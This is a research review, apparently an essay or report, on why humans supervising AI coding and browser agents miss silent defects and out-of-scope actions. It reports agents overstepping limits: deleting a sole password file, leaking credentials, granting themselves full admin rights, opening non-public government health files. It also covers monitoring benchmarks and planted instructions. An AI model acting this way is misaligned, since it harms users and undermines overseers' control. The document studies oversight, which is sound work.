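The first two tests provide no evidence about refunds, however often the developer runs them. Their results are equally likely with or without the defect, so the ratio L is 1. The test with a cancelled charge is better thought out than the one with a single charge, but it still checks for the wrong problem.

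The last row helps only if the developer notices that the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. Perhaps they hadn't worked out the right answer beforehand, so a plausible number looked correct. But misreading the output was much less common than never running a useful test. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had revealing evidence, but in 34 of the 43 misses they never produced such evidence.

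Two more participants found and fixed the defect in other ways, at least one by reading the code. In total, participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 (39%).

Participants improved in the second round because they ran better checks rather than more checks. They went beyond the supplied checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but the share who produced revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, and the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. The first increase could be due to chance, while the second is harder to attribute to chance.

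One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test capital letters, tried some, and saw the code fail. Others asked the agent to handle the edge cases or write the tests. This can work, but an agent that overlooked refunds when writing a function may overlook them again when testing it, and a developer who hasn't thought about refunds won't notice that they're missing.

### Can anyone tell when a reviewer is checking properly?

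Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Correcting a defect and testing the correction take time, so this difference doesn't show that participants would have caught the rest with five more minutes. They also spent longer on the class-merging task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes against 6.1), although far fewer of them found the class-merging defect.

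The experiment also recorded typing, mouse movements, gaze, heart activity and breathing. The clearest difference was that participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, though some of the pauses could have come after they found the problem. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish the two groups of tasks.

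Participants' eye movements, recorded with smart glasses, weren't a reliable guide either. Some differences appeared when the researchers pooled everyone's results, but disappeared or reversed when they compared the same person's successes and failures. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch showed no reliable difference. An employer who tracked reviewers' activity or gaze would therefore learn little about whether they were checking the right things.

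Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points out of five more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and having just found a bug probably makes people feel thorough.

### Does a visible failure put people on guard?

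In separate interviews for the same paper, 12 regular AI users said they checked less after an agent had done well a few times. An obvious mistake could make them careful again, as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The programming experiment gives weak support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code between the failure and the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

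A temporary increase in alertness can't explain the whole pattern. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a visible failure made people more careful for a while, detection should later have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance or differences between the participants probably explain part of the drop. The 50% rate right after a failure is only modestly above 39%, so any increase in alertness may be small.

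### Security flaws in code review

Security flaws are often silent because they cause no trouble until somebody attacks the program. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 participants reviewed a code change with one of two flaws, both failures to check what a user had entered. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The other let users enter an invalid quantity, for example an order for minus three items in a shop.

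45% of participants found the flaw in their code, and they were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the quantity flaw. Another 14% found it after the researchers told participants that the code they had just reviewed contained a vulnerability. The other 41% never found it, and 91% of them had the quantity flaw. If the two groups were the same size, about 75% of the people with the quantity flaw never found it, compared with about 7% of those with the SQL injection.

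The warning helped some people who hadn't been thinking about security. It helped people much less if they didn't know what an invalid quantity could do. Similarly, telling the billing participants about a bug wouldn't necessarily make them think of refunds.

*Less is More* (2022) tested how telling reviewers to look for security problems affects detection. It randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups. One received no security instructions, one was asked to focus on security, and the other two were also given a checklist, either a general one or one tailored to the code. Participants asked to focus on security were at least eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities. If this refers to odds, as it often does in such studies, detection could rise from 20% to 67%, for example. The checklists didn't improve detection further.

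This doesn't necessarily contradict Mackworth's finding that urging people to pay special attention didn't stop their performance from declining. His observers already knew what signal to look for and had to keep watching for two hours. The code reviewers had a single review task, and many may not have considered security part of it. An instruction can correct that misunderstanding without making anyone more alert. It may work less well on a developer's hundredth review, after they have heard it many times and found nothing.

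Both experiments predate today's coding agents, but their results probably still apply to people who review an agent's code, since an unchecked quantity looks the same whoever wrote it. A developer who asks an agent for a feature usually wants to know whether it works, so is more like the reviewers who were given no security instruction.

### Pilots and failing autopilots

People have supervised machines that can fail quietly for much longer than they have supervised AI agents. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, tested pilots in a light-aircraft simulator for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The pilots had been told that the study was about using autopilots in routine flying. In the first experiment, 29 pilots each faced four malfunctions, spaced 13 to 15 minutes apart. Three of them differed in how quickly the aircraft went off course:

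| Malfunction | Rate of change | Mean time for pilots who simply switched the autopilot off | Mean time for pilots who first overrode it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt roll | 6° per second | 5.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Gradual roll | 1° per second | 11.7 s | 37.5 s |
| Gradual change in pitch | 0.2° per second | 17.7 s | 46.2 s |

Three pilots never diagnosed the gradual pitch failure and flew by hand with the faulty autopilot still on.

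Pilots took longer to respond to gradual failures, but less had gone wrong by then. Assuming a constant roll rate in each case, the aircraft would have rolled about 35° before the average immediate response to the abrupt failure, but only about 12° before the response to the gradual one. A gradual failure isn't necessarily more dangerous, as long as the pilot can see its effects.

In a second experiment with 24 pilots, the attitude indicator (which shows how far the aircraft is tilting) slowly drifted away from the true angle, and the autopilot followed it into a bank. Pilots took an average of 49 seconds to recognise the general problem, and one took more than four minutes. They levelled the wings after about 22 seconds, so they usually corrected the symptom before they understood the cause. The aircraft still banked further on average than in an abrupt failure in the same experiment (48°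 against 38°), although it rolled much more slowly. The checks in the programming experiment similarly misled participants who trusted them, because the checks showed nothing wrong.

In the most dangerous malfunction, a motor that adjusts the aircraft's balance ran out of control and pushed the nose down. The autopilot compensated at first, so the problem was silent before it became obvious. Thirteen of the 24 pilots ended up flying too fast or heading for the ground. An audible alarm made no apparent difference: half of the pilots had one, and they accounted for seven of the 13 failures.

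These pilots had noticed something was wrong. Half of them acted within about six seconds, but switching off the autopilot didn't stop the motor permanently. They had to pull a circuit breaker, which took a median of 16 seconds. A coding agent can mask a fault in much the same way if it keeps adjusting a program until the error disappears. The developer then sees the problem later and further from its cause.

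### Drivers and silent failures

Researchers who study partly automated cars call a failure silent when the car gives no warning. In Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, 30 people each experienced 12 such failures in a simulator. The automation switched off with a barely noticeable movement, and only a dashboard display showed the change. Drivers took back control in all 360 cases, after about 1.5 seconds when they were watching the road and 2.2 seconds when they were also doing a touchscreen task. (The paper's text appears to swap these two averages, since it says that the touchscreen task slowed drivers down.)

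The drivers detected every failure, but they had been told to expect failures that came without warning. They still drifted into another lane in 50 of 356 cases, 35 of them during the touchscreen task. They also got faster with practice, from 2.2 seconds at the first failure of a given type to 1.6 seconds at the third.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) varied the severity of steering failures for 20 participants. Without a response, the car would have left the lane in about two to 20 seconds. Drivers responded about 0.64 seconds later for every additional second available. Like the pilots, they reacted more slowly to gradual failures but with a larger safety margin. They left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

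These drivers also expected failures, and each completed 192 trials. Mole and colleagues estimate that surprise might add about a second to the response. In their model, with that extra second, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures where it stopped turning on a typical rural or motorway bend. In a simulator study they cite, *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures*, drivers braked later after adaptive cruise control failed silently than when driving manually.

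Noticing the failure and reacting quickly may not be enough. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, none of 32 drivers stayed in their lane when the automation reached its limits on a bend. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to start steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

Most of these failures develop differently from those of AI agents, which limits the comparison. A drifting car keeps drifting, so a driver who misses the first sign soon gets a larger one. The billing function's mistake doesn't become more obvious over time. The function gives the right total for every member without a refund, so the mistake may stay hidden for months. A driver's response time also has no useful equivalent here, because a developer could spend an hour reviewing the function and never test a refund.

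A closer comparison to a silent change is a car that drives smoothly but hasn't detected a pedestrian. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure with 48 drivers in a simulator. The car's movement gives drivers no clue until it is nearly too late, so they have to compare what the car is doing with what they can see on the road. A developer reviewing an agent's code has less to go on than a driver who can see the pedestrian, because the developer has to imagine the situation that would reveal the problem, such as a customer asking for a refund.

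### Why did players of the game catch persistent changes?

Players of the browser game missed only 23.8% of persistent mutations, compared with 33.4% of threats in the category that combined exfiltration and code execution. This seems at odds with the programming experiment, where people failed to fix 61% of silent defects.

The difference is that the game showed players the change before it happened. A command that adds a line to the crontab has to name the crontab or the program that edits it, so players only had to recognise a suspicious change rather than search for one. The change becomes silent once the command has run. An upload may be just as visible in the prompt, but the player also has to judge where the data is going.

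The game's players spent about six seconds on each command, whereas the programmers spent several minutes on each task. The people and the kinds of change were too different for a direct comparison of the rates. But extra time evidently doesn't help much when people have no cue about where to look.

A permission prompt doesn't always show the change, because an agent can add a scheduled job through a script or edit a settings file without asking. A user who catches most suspicious crontab commands could therefore still miss most of the scheduled jobs an agent creates.

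## Why is it hard to notice an agent exceeding its task?

A scope violation can look normal even when it is fully visible. A command such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials` is a violation only if it goes beyond the task, so a reviewer has to check it against the task. Players of the browser game missed 35.0% of scope violations.

### The same command in two tasks

An invented example shows how much the task matters. Suppose a developer has an agent set up cloud services in half its tasks and fix the layout of web pages in the other half. The agent has a good reason to read the credentials file in one cloud task in 20, but in only one layout task in 10,000. It also reads the file for no good reason in one task in 1,000 of each kind.

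| What the reviewer remembers | Chance that a request to read the file is a violation |
|---|---|
| The agent is setting up a cloud service | 2% |
| The agent is fixing a layout | 91% |
| Neither | 4% |

A reviewer should block the command because the agent is supposed to be fixing a layout, but a reviewer who has forgotten the task will see a request that is nearly always fine. The task is easy to forget because the user may have typed it an hour and dozens of approval prompts ago, and most of these prompts show only a line of command text.

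Researchers who test agents for this problem have to say exactly what counts as going too far. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, an action a exceeds its scope if

a ∉ A, and either W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ∩ S ≠ ∅

An agent exceeds its task when it takes an action that the user has not authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and that action either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the folder that holds the user's SSH keys. A program can record what an agent changes and reads, but it is harder to determine what the user has authorised, because users rarely write it down.

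*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines an agent's "effective mandate" as whatever a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. Its graders are told to score how far an action exceeds that mandate separately from how much harm it could do, and to give no credit for carrying out an unauthorised action well.

### A boundary that nobody wrote down

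Qu and colleagues describe a user who casually asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two project files, two pieces of junk and a file called `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a production system. Three of the four agents they tested deleted `.env.old`. These agents ran without permission prompts, but a reviewer might well have approved the deletion, since "old" suggests that nobody needs the file and the request to tidy up doesn't specify whether to delete it.

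Agents stay within their task much more often when the user states the boundary. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code pairs of requests that were identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. The agent exceeded its scope in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of the runs without it. The experiment had no human reviewers, but a written boundary would presumably help them too, because they could check each command against it instead of relying on memory.

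Writing such a boundary is hard. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed, and agents missed things that seemed obvious to the developers. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. One developer described having about 15 seconds to put a request into words, which leaves little time to list everything the agent shouldn't touch.

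General rules don't necessarily set the missing boundary either. Before the simulated day began, 35 of Yan's participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the action came up.

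This group let through 148 of 245 actions that went beyond the day's goals (60%), compared with 40% for the people who judged every action. They approved 133 of the 148 themselves, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. A rule about spending doesn't define which purchases belong to the task, so participants still had to work that out when the prompt appeared.

### Is it a violation to read `~/.zshrc`?

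Players of the game approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a user's shell settings and any access keys stored with them, 45.9% of the time. scalex.dev calls it the game's most divisive command, although players split slightly more evenly over `npm run setup`. Players may not have read the script that `npm run setup` runs, whereas some disputed that `cat ~/.zshrc` was a threat.

Careful players could have produced this approval rate. If 40% of players keep no secrets in the file and always approve the command, and the other 60% approve it one time in ten, the overall rate would be 46%. But players who didn't know what the file contained could have produced the same rate, and because the game recorded only decisions, its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

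scalex.dev accepts the players' objection, since the agent can't know in advance whether the file holds secrets, but still thinks agents shouldn't have direct access to it.

Players may also have been judging harm, whereas the game's category is about scope. A player might think "there's nothing secret in mine", but Qu and colleagues' list of sensitive places includes settings files of this type, so under their definition an unauthorised read counts whatever the file contains. But the agent would have a good reason to read the file if the user had asked why a newly installed program won't start, because the file often sets where the shell looks for programs.

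Leaving out one disputed command, `cat ~/.zshrc`, would lower the miss rate for scope violations only slightly, from 35.0% to about 33.6% if the category has nine commands. That is still far above the 11.7% for destructive commands. Disagreement would have to explain about two thirds of the missed scope violations before they looked as easy to catch as destructive commands.

### How well people agree when they have the full record

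Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, measured agreement for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their dataset, MisActBench, contains 2,264 steps from 558 recorded sessions. They count a step as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences and could reasonably contribute to the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful step can still be aligned.

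Three annotators independently labelled each step as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action:

- following malicious instructions that somebody had planted on the screen (562 steps)
- causing harm by mistake (210 steps)
- doing something harmless but irrelevant to the task (228 steps)

Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

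P is how often two annotators gave the same step the same label, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. The final shares of the four labels imply a Pₑ of about 0.39, so P was about 0.90.

Whether an agent has exceeded its task is not just a matter of opinion, but annotators probably agree less about borderline commands than about the steps labelled here. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty areas. More than half of the misaligned steps followed planted instructions, and the researchers created others by inserting a detour, such as deleting a file, into an ordinary session. Steps like these are easier to classify than a coding agent briefly reading a settings file. When Qu and colleagues had 50 of their runs labelled again, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.73.

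Ning and colleagues also tested existing software that compares an agent's actions with the user's task, and it tended to flag too many steps. Task Shield, for example, running on GPT-5.1 Instant, caught 89% of the misaligned steps, but nearly half of the steps it flagged were aligned.

### What practitioners weigh when they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. The interviews covered how they used agents, answered permission requests and kept track of the work. The researchers then turned the recurring answers into a survey to see whether a wider group recognised them. They recruited 115 respondents through professional contacts and social media, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

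Among respondents, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% said they looked more carefully at unexpected requests. But this only helps if they notice the mismatch. When asked how they review requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that practitioners also think about what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. In the study, 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee asks why the agent is trying to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally. The same person relies on backups and version history to recover from mistakes. The paper recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible.

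These habits suit destructive actions better than scope violations. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and nearly all respondents were more comfortable granting read-only access. But `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, `cat ~/.kube/config` and `cat ~/.zshrc` can expose sensitive data even though they only read files. Although 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, someone who follows that rule could still approve one of these commands because it looks like a harmless read.

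The survey can't confirm this explanation because it measured general preferences rather than actual decisions. People who volunteer for a survey about agent permissions may also care more about permissions than most people do.

### When the agent already has permission

An agent can do more than the user asked while staying within its permissions, and a prompt that appears only when an agent needs wider access can't catch this. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project.

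Refusing a request doesn't necessarily make clear what the agent is allowed to do either. A third interviewee turned down several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. Someone who denies a command may mean "don't use this command" or "don't try to do this at all", and the deny button doesn't show which.

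An agent can exceed its task even when the request states a clear limit. An employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude instead chose a cloud role (a named set of permissions) that gave full administrative control over the account. Auto mode's classifier flagged the role as going far beyond the request.

A human reviewer would have needed to know what the role allowed, and its name might not have made that clear. Finishing the task wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because full control includes access to billing, so whoever needed the billing data would have been able to see it. The extra permissions might have stayed in place until somebody misused them. Anthropic chose this case as one of three successes, so it doesn't show how often agents overreach like this or how often people would notice.

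### Checking the plan and the result

Developers can often check an agent's work without following every action. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four kinds of oversight in their interviews: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing what it produced. The developers rarely watched agents run and talked most about reviewing the results.

Several reviewers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. People seem to take plans seriously, and Claude Code users reject them far more often than single commands. But when an agent goes beyond its task, the extra action is often missing from the plan. A reviewer who studies the plan closely but assumes the agent followed it will miss those actions.

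Passing tests also reassured the developers. Tests can show that a requested feature works, but they rarely check whether the agent did anything else. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that overstep harmless requests, describes a data-migration task in which four combinations of agent and model all leaked production passwords. An agent that kept to its task would have referred to the passwords only through environment variables, which are named values a program looks up when it runs. An agent can leak the passwords and still move all the data correctly, so a user who checks only the result would see a success.

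Reviewing the changes line by line catches extra edits better. It is also tiring, because the developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix, in case the agent had changed something unrelated. A list of changes also leaves out files the agent only read. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.9% of respondents said they review an agent's changes by hand, but only 26.2% of those asked about oversight said they watch which files it reads.

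Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews are more useful for explaining how developers check agents than for estimating how common each method is. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave agents small tasks. One participant said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. Longer tasks are now more common, so developers may miss more today if they use the shortcuts that worked well enough in 2025.

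### Choices that the agent doesn't mention

An agent also has to make many decisions that the user's request leaves open. For example, it might drop incomplete records from an analysis, which changes whom the results describe. This may be reasonable, but the user would probably want to know.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench to see whether AI models can find consequential choices like this. It has three parts:

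- SpecGAP deletes conditions from a task description. The model has to find behaviour in the finished program that the shortened description no longer covers.
- SilentSwap changes what a program does without causing its existing tests to fail. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct answers also accepts answers with a similar meaning, so its scores no longer mean the same thing.
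- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions and cuts each one off just before the user objects to something. The model has to identify the choice that the user is about to question, such as a clean-up that deletes data the user wanted to keep.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to testing what a reviewer has to do. Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 at identifying the choice that drew an objection. A method that organised the evidence for them raised most of the scores, but the highest was still only 0.52. Fatigue doesn't affect these models, and they could read everything that came before the objection, so the difficulty isn't only due to tired reviewers. The test didn't include people, so it doesn't show how often they would find the same choices.

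Human reviewers checked the answers and reached agreement on 93 of 100 sessions. But they were confirming a choice that the user had already pointed out by objecting, which is much easier than finding it in a long session. The test also leaves out choices that no user ever noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

### A violation that took weeks to discover

Even the company running an agent may not notice for weeks that it has exceeded its task. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agent had been researching public spending on medicine and had opened non-public files.

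This happened on 18 June, but OpenAI discovered it only on 11 August, 54 days later, while investigating unwanted behaviour by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's own systems hadn't detected the access either, and that Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

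Some security researchers doubt that the agent hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The dispute is about how the agent reached the files, not how long OpenAI took to find out.

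## Where does attention go while a person watches an agent work?

A reviewer who remembers the task and understands every command can still miss an action because they are focused on something else. The risk is greatest when they watch the agent live and have to keep up with it. Most of the relevant experiments used basketball videos, photographs and medical scans, and only one put people in charge of an agent.

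### Missing something in plain view

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Afterwards, 46% of viewers didn't report the intruder, even when the last question was specifically about it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else.

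Half of the videos were see-through overlays of separately filmed scenes, which made the intruder harder to see. With ordinary footage, 33% of viewers missed it. In an extra test, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of 12 viewers still missed it.

Viewers were less likely to notice the intruder when their counting task was harder. Among those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, 45% noticed, compared with 64% of those who kept a single count. In an earlier experiment that Simons and Chabris describe, people who watched without counting always noticed the umbrella woman.

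Like the video's viewers, who were counting, someone following an agent's progress may be checking for something specific, such as whether the tests pass or whether the agent has found the right flight. This leaves less attention for an unrelated command. But a reviewer usually knows that agents sometimes do things they shouldn't, while the viewers had no reason to expect an intruder.

Even experienced people can miss things in plain view. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. People can evidently look at something without noticing it, which may be one reason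 why gaze didn't reliably indicate who caught the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

Missing a gorilla in a scan doesn't harm the patient, and a radiologist who missed one might still have reported a tumour in the same place. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes some other studies that therefore used medically important unexpected findings, such as a large breast mass. It also reports that radiologists who find one abnormality can become less likely to notice others in the image. Similarly, a developer who finds a bug in an agent's work might overlook a second problem beside it.

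All these experiments rely on what people say they saw. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer evidence that people can have some awareness of an object without knowingly seeing it. Such awareness would help a reviewer only if it was enough to make them stop the agent.

### Changes that don't catch the eye

People can also fail to see that something has changed, which psychologists call change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with an altered copy in which an object had vanished, moved or changed colour. Each image appeared for about a quarter of a second, followed by a grey blank of 80 milliseconds. Ten people pressed a key as soon as they saw the change.

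| Display | Average time to find the change |
|---|---|
| No blank between the images | 0.9 s |
| With blanks, change to a central object | 4.7 s |
| With blanks, change to a marginal object | 10.9 s |

An object counted as central if at least three of five other people had mentioned it when describing the scene, and as marginal if none had. Viewers took more than twice as long to find changes to marginal objects, although these changes covered over 20% more of the picture on average. For some images, viewers needed more than 50 seconds.

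According to Rensink and colleagues, a change in a picture normally creates a flash of movement that draws attention to it. A blank screen between the original and changed versions makes the whole picture flicker, so viewers lose that signal and have to check one object after another. Viewers found the change much faster when a word on the screen named the changed part in advance, so the blanks hadn't made the change too hard to see.

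A browser agent that jumps between pages may have a similar effect on the person watching. If an extra item appears in the shopping cart while the whole page reloads, the item's appearance doesn't stand out, because everything else on the page is changing too. A developer who sees a settings file before and after an agent's work, with an hour of other screens in between, also sees no movement to draw the eye to what changed.

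Unlike the people counting passes, these viewers knew something would change, and they nearly always found the change eventually. Someone watching an agent has less time. If the agent takes a step every three seconds (an invented figure), it will have taken three more steps by the time a viewer who needs 11 seconds spots a change.

### Relying on a system that usually works

People may also stop looking because the machine seems to be doing well. Researchers call it automation complacency when someone checks an automated system less than its actual risk of failure warrants.

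In a classic experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched for malfunctions. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than when its reliability kept changing. This difference emerged within about 20 minutes. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, they did it very well. In a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) also concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention.

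Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a person using an agent is often pursuing their own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and trying to foresee what could go wrong. They also argue that people who mostly watch lose track of the situation and are then badly prepared to step in when needed. This is a position paper that applies older research to agents, so it doesn't show how large these effects are.

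Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user becomes complacent and its failures are harder to notice. Complacency may also help explain why detection declined over a session in Anthropic's experiment.

Watching an agent less closely can be reasonable. A user who does something else while a dependable agent tidies a folder of holiday photos is probably using their time well. The user is complacent if they pay just as little attention when the agent is working on a production database.

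### Fixing on one source of information

Attentional tunnelling means staying fixed on one source of information and neglecting others that matter. Simons and Chabris cite a 1989 experiment by Haines in which pilots landed a simulated plane using flight information projected onto the windscreen. Some did not notice another plane blocking the runway, even though it was in the same field of view as the flight information.

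A person can choose a sensible part of an agent's work to watch and still miss an error. Passi and Singh describe how Ryo, the lead researcher in the biology laboratory they studied, checks an agent's analysis of a walking fly. He looks at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in turn. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But agents sometimes move data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The legs on the graph may still alternate, so the analysis looks right.

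### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how people supervise an agent on manipulative websites. They built 16 web pages for shopping, social media and video streaming, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes or tricks users into a choice. In Zoom sessions of about an hour, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight.

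The researchers used recordings of Operator so that the agent behaved the same way for everyone. Participants approved its actions by letting the video play and rejected them by skipping the task. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation, but asked them in a questionnaire after each task whether they had seen anything deceptive, so participants may have become suspicious after the first questionnaire.

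The researchers had already run Operator on the same pages without a supervisor. The table includes those results because they affect how much credit the supervisors deserve.

| What the page did | Operator without a supervisor | People avoiding the trap alone | People avoiding it while supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanded an account before the user could comment | Asked the user | 40% | 25% |
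| Buried a data-sharing clause in long terms | Asked the user | 20% | 33% |
| Made subscribers share personal data with partners | Asked the user | 25% | 50% |
| Ticked a data-sharing box in advance | Asked the user | 33% | 80% |
| Worded a data-sharing box confusingly | Asked the user | 45% | 82% |
| Advertised how many people had bought a product | Avoided | 100% | 91% |
| Disguised adverts as search results | Avoided | 70% | 92% |
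| Slipped an extra item into the cart | Avoided | 70% | 100% |
| Used emotional language to sell a product | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Kept asking for the user's location | Avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Made the expensive plan stand out | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Claimed that a product was nearly sold out | Avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Added steps to a cancellation | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Hid a privacy setting among many options | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
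| Showed a countdown beside a product | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Used guilt to discourage a cancellation | Avoided | 100% | 100% |

In ten of the 16 tasks Tang and colleagues tested, participants were less likely to fall for the trap when they supervised the agent. In four others, everyone avoided the trap whether or not they supervised, and in the remaining two, supervisors fell for it more often. Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that participants were less likely to fall for the trap in 14 tasks when they supervised.

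Each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people. For compulsory accounts, 4 of 10 people avoided the trap alone and 3 of 12 did while supervising, so the fall from 40% to 25% is very weak evidence of a real decline. The largest improvement, for the box ticked in advance, was from 4 of 12 to 8 of 10. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide in a single comparison, but one such gap among 16 comparisons is less surprising.

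The overall difference is more convincing because it is unlikely to be due to chance. Going by the percentages, people fell for the trap in 49 of 176 tasks when working alone and in 28 of 176 when supervising.

### Who avoided the traps?

Tang and colleagues credit the improvement to caution. Supervisors often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a trap without spotting it.

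Operator's own behaviour probably explains much of the rest. It avoided 11 of the 16 traps when nobody was supervising it. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, anyone who let them play would have avoided those traps too. People fell for these 11 traps 12 times when working alone and twice when supervising. One of the 11 was the item slipped into the cart, where avoidance rose from 70% to 100%, so that improvement may be due more to Operator than to its supervisors.

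Supervisors could even make things worse by overruling a good choice. The study's notes on why people failed include two cases in which a person disagreed with the agent and then misjudged the page, once because they relied on how popular a product seemed.

In the other five tasks, Operator had stopped to ask the user, which left the decision to a person. These tasks account for 26 of the supervisors' 28 failures. People working alone failed at the same five tasks 37 times, so supervision still seems to have helped, but nearly all of the gain came from the two data-sharing boxes:

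| Type of trap | Failures alone | Failures while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The two data-sharing boxes | 14 of 23 | 4 of 21 |
| Compulsory accounts, buried terms and forced sharing | 23 of 32 | 22 of 34 |

In the three tasks in the second row, participants could avoid the trap only by giving up on the task. Some may have noticed what the page required and considered it reasonable or normal. One thought it was normal to need an account to post. The study counted accepting the requirement as falling for the trap, so the low rates for these tasks reflect both people who overlooked the requirement and people who accepted it.

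The study also had no harmless pages on which to measure false alarms, so we can't tell whether supervising made people better at recognising manipulation or only quicker to stop.

### Did supervisors notice less?

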